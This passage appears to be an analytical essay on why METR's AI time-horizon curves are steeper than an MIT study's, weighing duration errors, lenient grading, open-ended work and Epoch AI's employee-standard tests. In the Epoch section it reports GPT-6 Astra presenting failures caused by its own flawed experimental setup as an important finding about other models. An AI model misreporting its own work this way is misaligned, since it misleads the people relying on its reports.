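In the MIT study, a tenfold increase in task duration lowers a 60% success rate by about 8 percentage points at the April slope of -0.31, and by about 7 at the July slope of -0.27. Mertens and colleagues also fitted one curve to METR's data and got a slope of -1.08, which lowers the same 60% rate by 26 points.

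That comparison is fair only if both slopes describe a tenfold increase in task length. The MIT slopes do, but METR doesn't specify the base of the logarithm in its formula, and Mertens and colleagues don't state the unit of the -1.08. METR's published horizons provide a check. Kwa and colleagues report that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. Moving from 50% to 80% raises the log-odds by 1.39. If that takes a fivefold reduction in length, which is 0.70 on a base-10 log scale, the slope for a single model is -1.39 / 0.70, or about -2 per tenfold increase in length.

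A slope of -1.08 for all models together fits this, because combining models of very different ability flattens the curve. Suppose one model fails on everything longer than a minute and another on everything longer than an hour. Each drops sharply, but their average declines in two smaller steps. If the -1.08 referred to a natural logarithm instead, it would equal -2.5 for a tenfold increase, making the combined curve steeper than the typical single-model curve. The units therefore almost certainly match.

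The check also shows that the disagreement is larger than the published comparison suggests. In the July revision, Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve to each of their models and found that few were steeper than the combined curve. Allowing each model its own overall success level changed the slope only from -0.24 to -0.25, after adjusting for workers' characteristics. For a single model, a tenfold increase in task length lowers success from 60% to about 17% in METR's data but only to about 53% in the MIT data.

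Some individual models in METR's tests may have even steeper curves. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), METR's March 2026 figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about 55 minutes for the 50% horizon and 20 minutes for the 80% horizon. Those figures imply a slope of roughly -3.2. Combining models flattens METR's curve much more than MIT's, so it can't explain why the MIT curve is flatter.

### Very short tasks

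Some of METR's tasks take only a few seconds, and nearly every recent model gets them right. O*NET has no tasks that short. These easy tasks could make METR's curve look steep. But when Mertens and colleagues left out the shortest ones, using a cut-off they don't give, the slope changed only from -1.08 to -0.99. A tenfold increase in task length would still lower the success rate by 24 points.

Limiting METR's data to the range of task lengths that the MIT study covers would probably leave most of the gap between the two studies in place. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty in METR's data is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, but few of the MIT tasks are that short. In July, nine-tenths of the ratings were for tasks of half an hour or more, where difficulty rises again in METR's data.

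### Errors in the reported durations

Random errors in workers' time estimates make the curve look flatter, so Mertens and colleagues ran their July simulation to find how much error would explain the gap. They assumed that METR's slope of -1.08 held for their own tasks, added random errors to the durations and fitted the curve again. The slope flattened to -0.27 only when the median error reached a factor of 5.5. At that level, half of two-hour tasks would be recorded as taking either more than 11 hours or less than 22 minutes. The researchers called an error of that size implausibly large.

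Their threshold is too high, though. The simulation treats the durations workers reported as correct and adds errors to them, but those durations already contain any errors the workers made. In the July data, the middle 80% of reported durations run from half an hour to 25 hours, a factor of 50. Adding the simulated errors would widen that range to a factor of roughly 2,000.

A standard formula for the effect of random errors gives the researchers' figure of 5.5 if the errors come on top of the reported durations. If the durations already include the errors, it gives a median error of only about 2.4. Workers could easily be that far off, but the true durations of the middle 80% of tasks would then span a factor of only seven. A collection that includes both restaurant bills and leadership programmes surely varies more than that.

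Random errors are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but they may explain a meaningful part of it. If the median error were a factor of two, the true slope would be about -0.5 instead of -0.27, and a tenfold increase in duration would mean a drop of 12 points instead of 7.

An error of that size is believable because the time a task takes depends heavily on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If every worker in the MIT study had overestimated task times by the same factor, the slope wouldn't change. But some workers will have imagined a newcomer doing the task and others a veteran, which adds random error.

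Consistent errors can also flatten the curve. For another set of software problems, METR found that people underestimated the times for the easiest ones the most. If MIT workers did the same, the reported durations would be too spread out and the slope too flat. This can't be the main explanation either, because workers would have had to report every tenfold difference in duration as a ten-thousandfold one to turn METR's slope into the MIT one.

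### Open-ended work

Mertens and colleagues think the kind of work may be the most important reason. Most of METR's tasks have a definite solution, such as finding a bug, while many O*NET tasks have several acceptable answers and require a wider mix of knowledge.

Subject matter alone doesn't fully explain the difference. If software work had an inherently steep curve, the curve should be steep in the MIT data too. In July, the slope for computer and mathematical jobs was -0.29, close to the overall -0.27, and its margin of error ran only from about -0.41 to -0.17. The computing tasks in the MIT study also took 20 hours on average, so they included plenty of long ones.

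A better explanation is that the models had to do different things. In METR's tests, a model carries out the work step by step and can go wrong at any point. In 12 of the 31 failed GPT-4 attempts that Kwa and colleagues examined, a version of the model kept repeating an action that didn't work. In 16 of 32 failed attempts, o1 gave up too early. A model that writes a single answer of at most 700 words has much less opportunity to fail in these ways, whether the task would take a person an hour or a week.

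Two papers give reasons to expect models to do worse on ordinary office work than on METR's tests. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) adds that reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, works best on tasks a program can score.

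In April, the MIT study put the 50% horizon of the best models for the second quarter of 2024 at about three hours, compared with 8 to 15 minutes in METR's data. Part of the reason for the gap is that the MIT scenarios aren't messy in METR's sense, since each includes the facts the model needs. The researchers warn against comparing the two horizons directly. With a pass mark of 8, their estimate is nine minutes, which is within METR's range.

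### Lenient and noisy grading

Errors in the ratings could also flatten the curve, but the July simulation covers only errors in the durations. An automated software test will usually reject a long piece of work because of one fault, while a worker reading a plausible plan may never notice a fault in it.

Purely random mistakes would have to be extremely common to explain the gap, but leniency could explain it with fewer mistakes. Suppose the MIT answers would show METR's slope of -1.08 under strict checking. Suppose also that workers never reject a good answer, but pass 33% of bad ones on shorter tasks and 43% on tasks ten times as long. The measured success rate would then fall from 60% on the shorter tasks to 54% on the longer ones, about as much as in the July data.

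The July results limit how lenient workers can have been. According to the researchers' equation, small models released before 2025 passed about 43% of five-day tasks. Even if all their answers to those tasks were bad, workers can't have passed more than about 43% of bad answers. The example above assumes that maximum, so leniency could explain the gap with METR's combined curve only in an extreme case. It couldn't fully explain the gap with a typical single-model curve from METR, because the same leniency would still leave a fall from 60% to 48%.

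Smaller errors in durations and ratings could still add up, especially if the scenarios had already removed many of the steps that make long tasks hard. That combination is more believable than any single explanation, and it means that much of the flatness may come from the test rather than the work.

A good test would be to run METR's tasks through the MIT procedure, with GPT-5 turning each one into a 150-word scenario and engineers rating the written answers from 1 to 9. If the slope went from steep to flat, the format and grading would be responsible, because the underlying tasks would be the same. Comparing ratings from engineers who ran code with ratings from those who didn't would also show how much a closer check matters.

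### Epoch AI's employee standard

In autumn 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could do its employees' work. The models were much newer than those in the MIT study, but Epoch's assessment was harsher. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round tested six models on 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, as employees do.

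Epoch's staff listed what they would expect of a colleague's work on each task and graded the models against that list. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to AI. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is "still a failed task", because a manager would have rejected or revised each piece of work.

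In one research task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the write-up might well have accepted that finding. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style and still produced a cluttered chart. The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that calls for judgement.

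Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A top benchmark ranking therefore doesn't guarantee that a colleague would accept the model's work.

Epoch's 65% and the MIT study's 60% measure different things. Epoch's figure is the average share of requirements that a piece of work meets, while the MIT figure is the share of answers that workers would accept without edits. If Epoch counted only work that met every requirement, as an employer deciding whether to automate would, the success rate in November would be zero. If the MIT group averaged its scores instead of using a pass mark, it would report 6.92 out of 9 for July.

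The graders also had different reasons to check the work closely. Epoch's staff knew what they needed from a piece of research and would have to deal with its mistakes, while workers in the MIT study predicted what a hypothetical manager would think of an answer nobody would use.

This doesn't show that Epoch's staff would have failed the MIT answers, because Epoch's tasks were harder and required much more than a page of text. Eleven tasks at one research group are also weak evidence about the work of waiters or pharmacists. Epoch removed a basic charting task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, so "none" partly depends on which tasks remained. If Epoch's staff and Prolific workers graded the same answers, the difference between their verdicts would measure the effect of the grader alone.

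An earlier test of freelance work also shows how much the result depends on the task and the standard. In the Remote Labor Index, Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, gave AI agents complete freelance projects and asked whether a client would accept the results. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in 2025. That same year, experts judged nearly half of Claude Opus 4.1's work for GDPval to be at least as good as a professional's. About 36% of the failed Remote Labor Index projects had missing or damaged files, which can't happen in the MIT study because every answer is a page of text.
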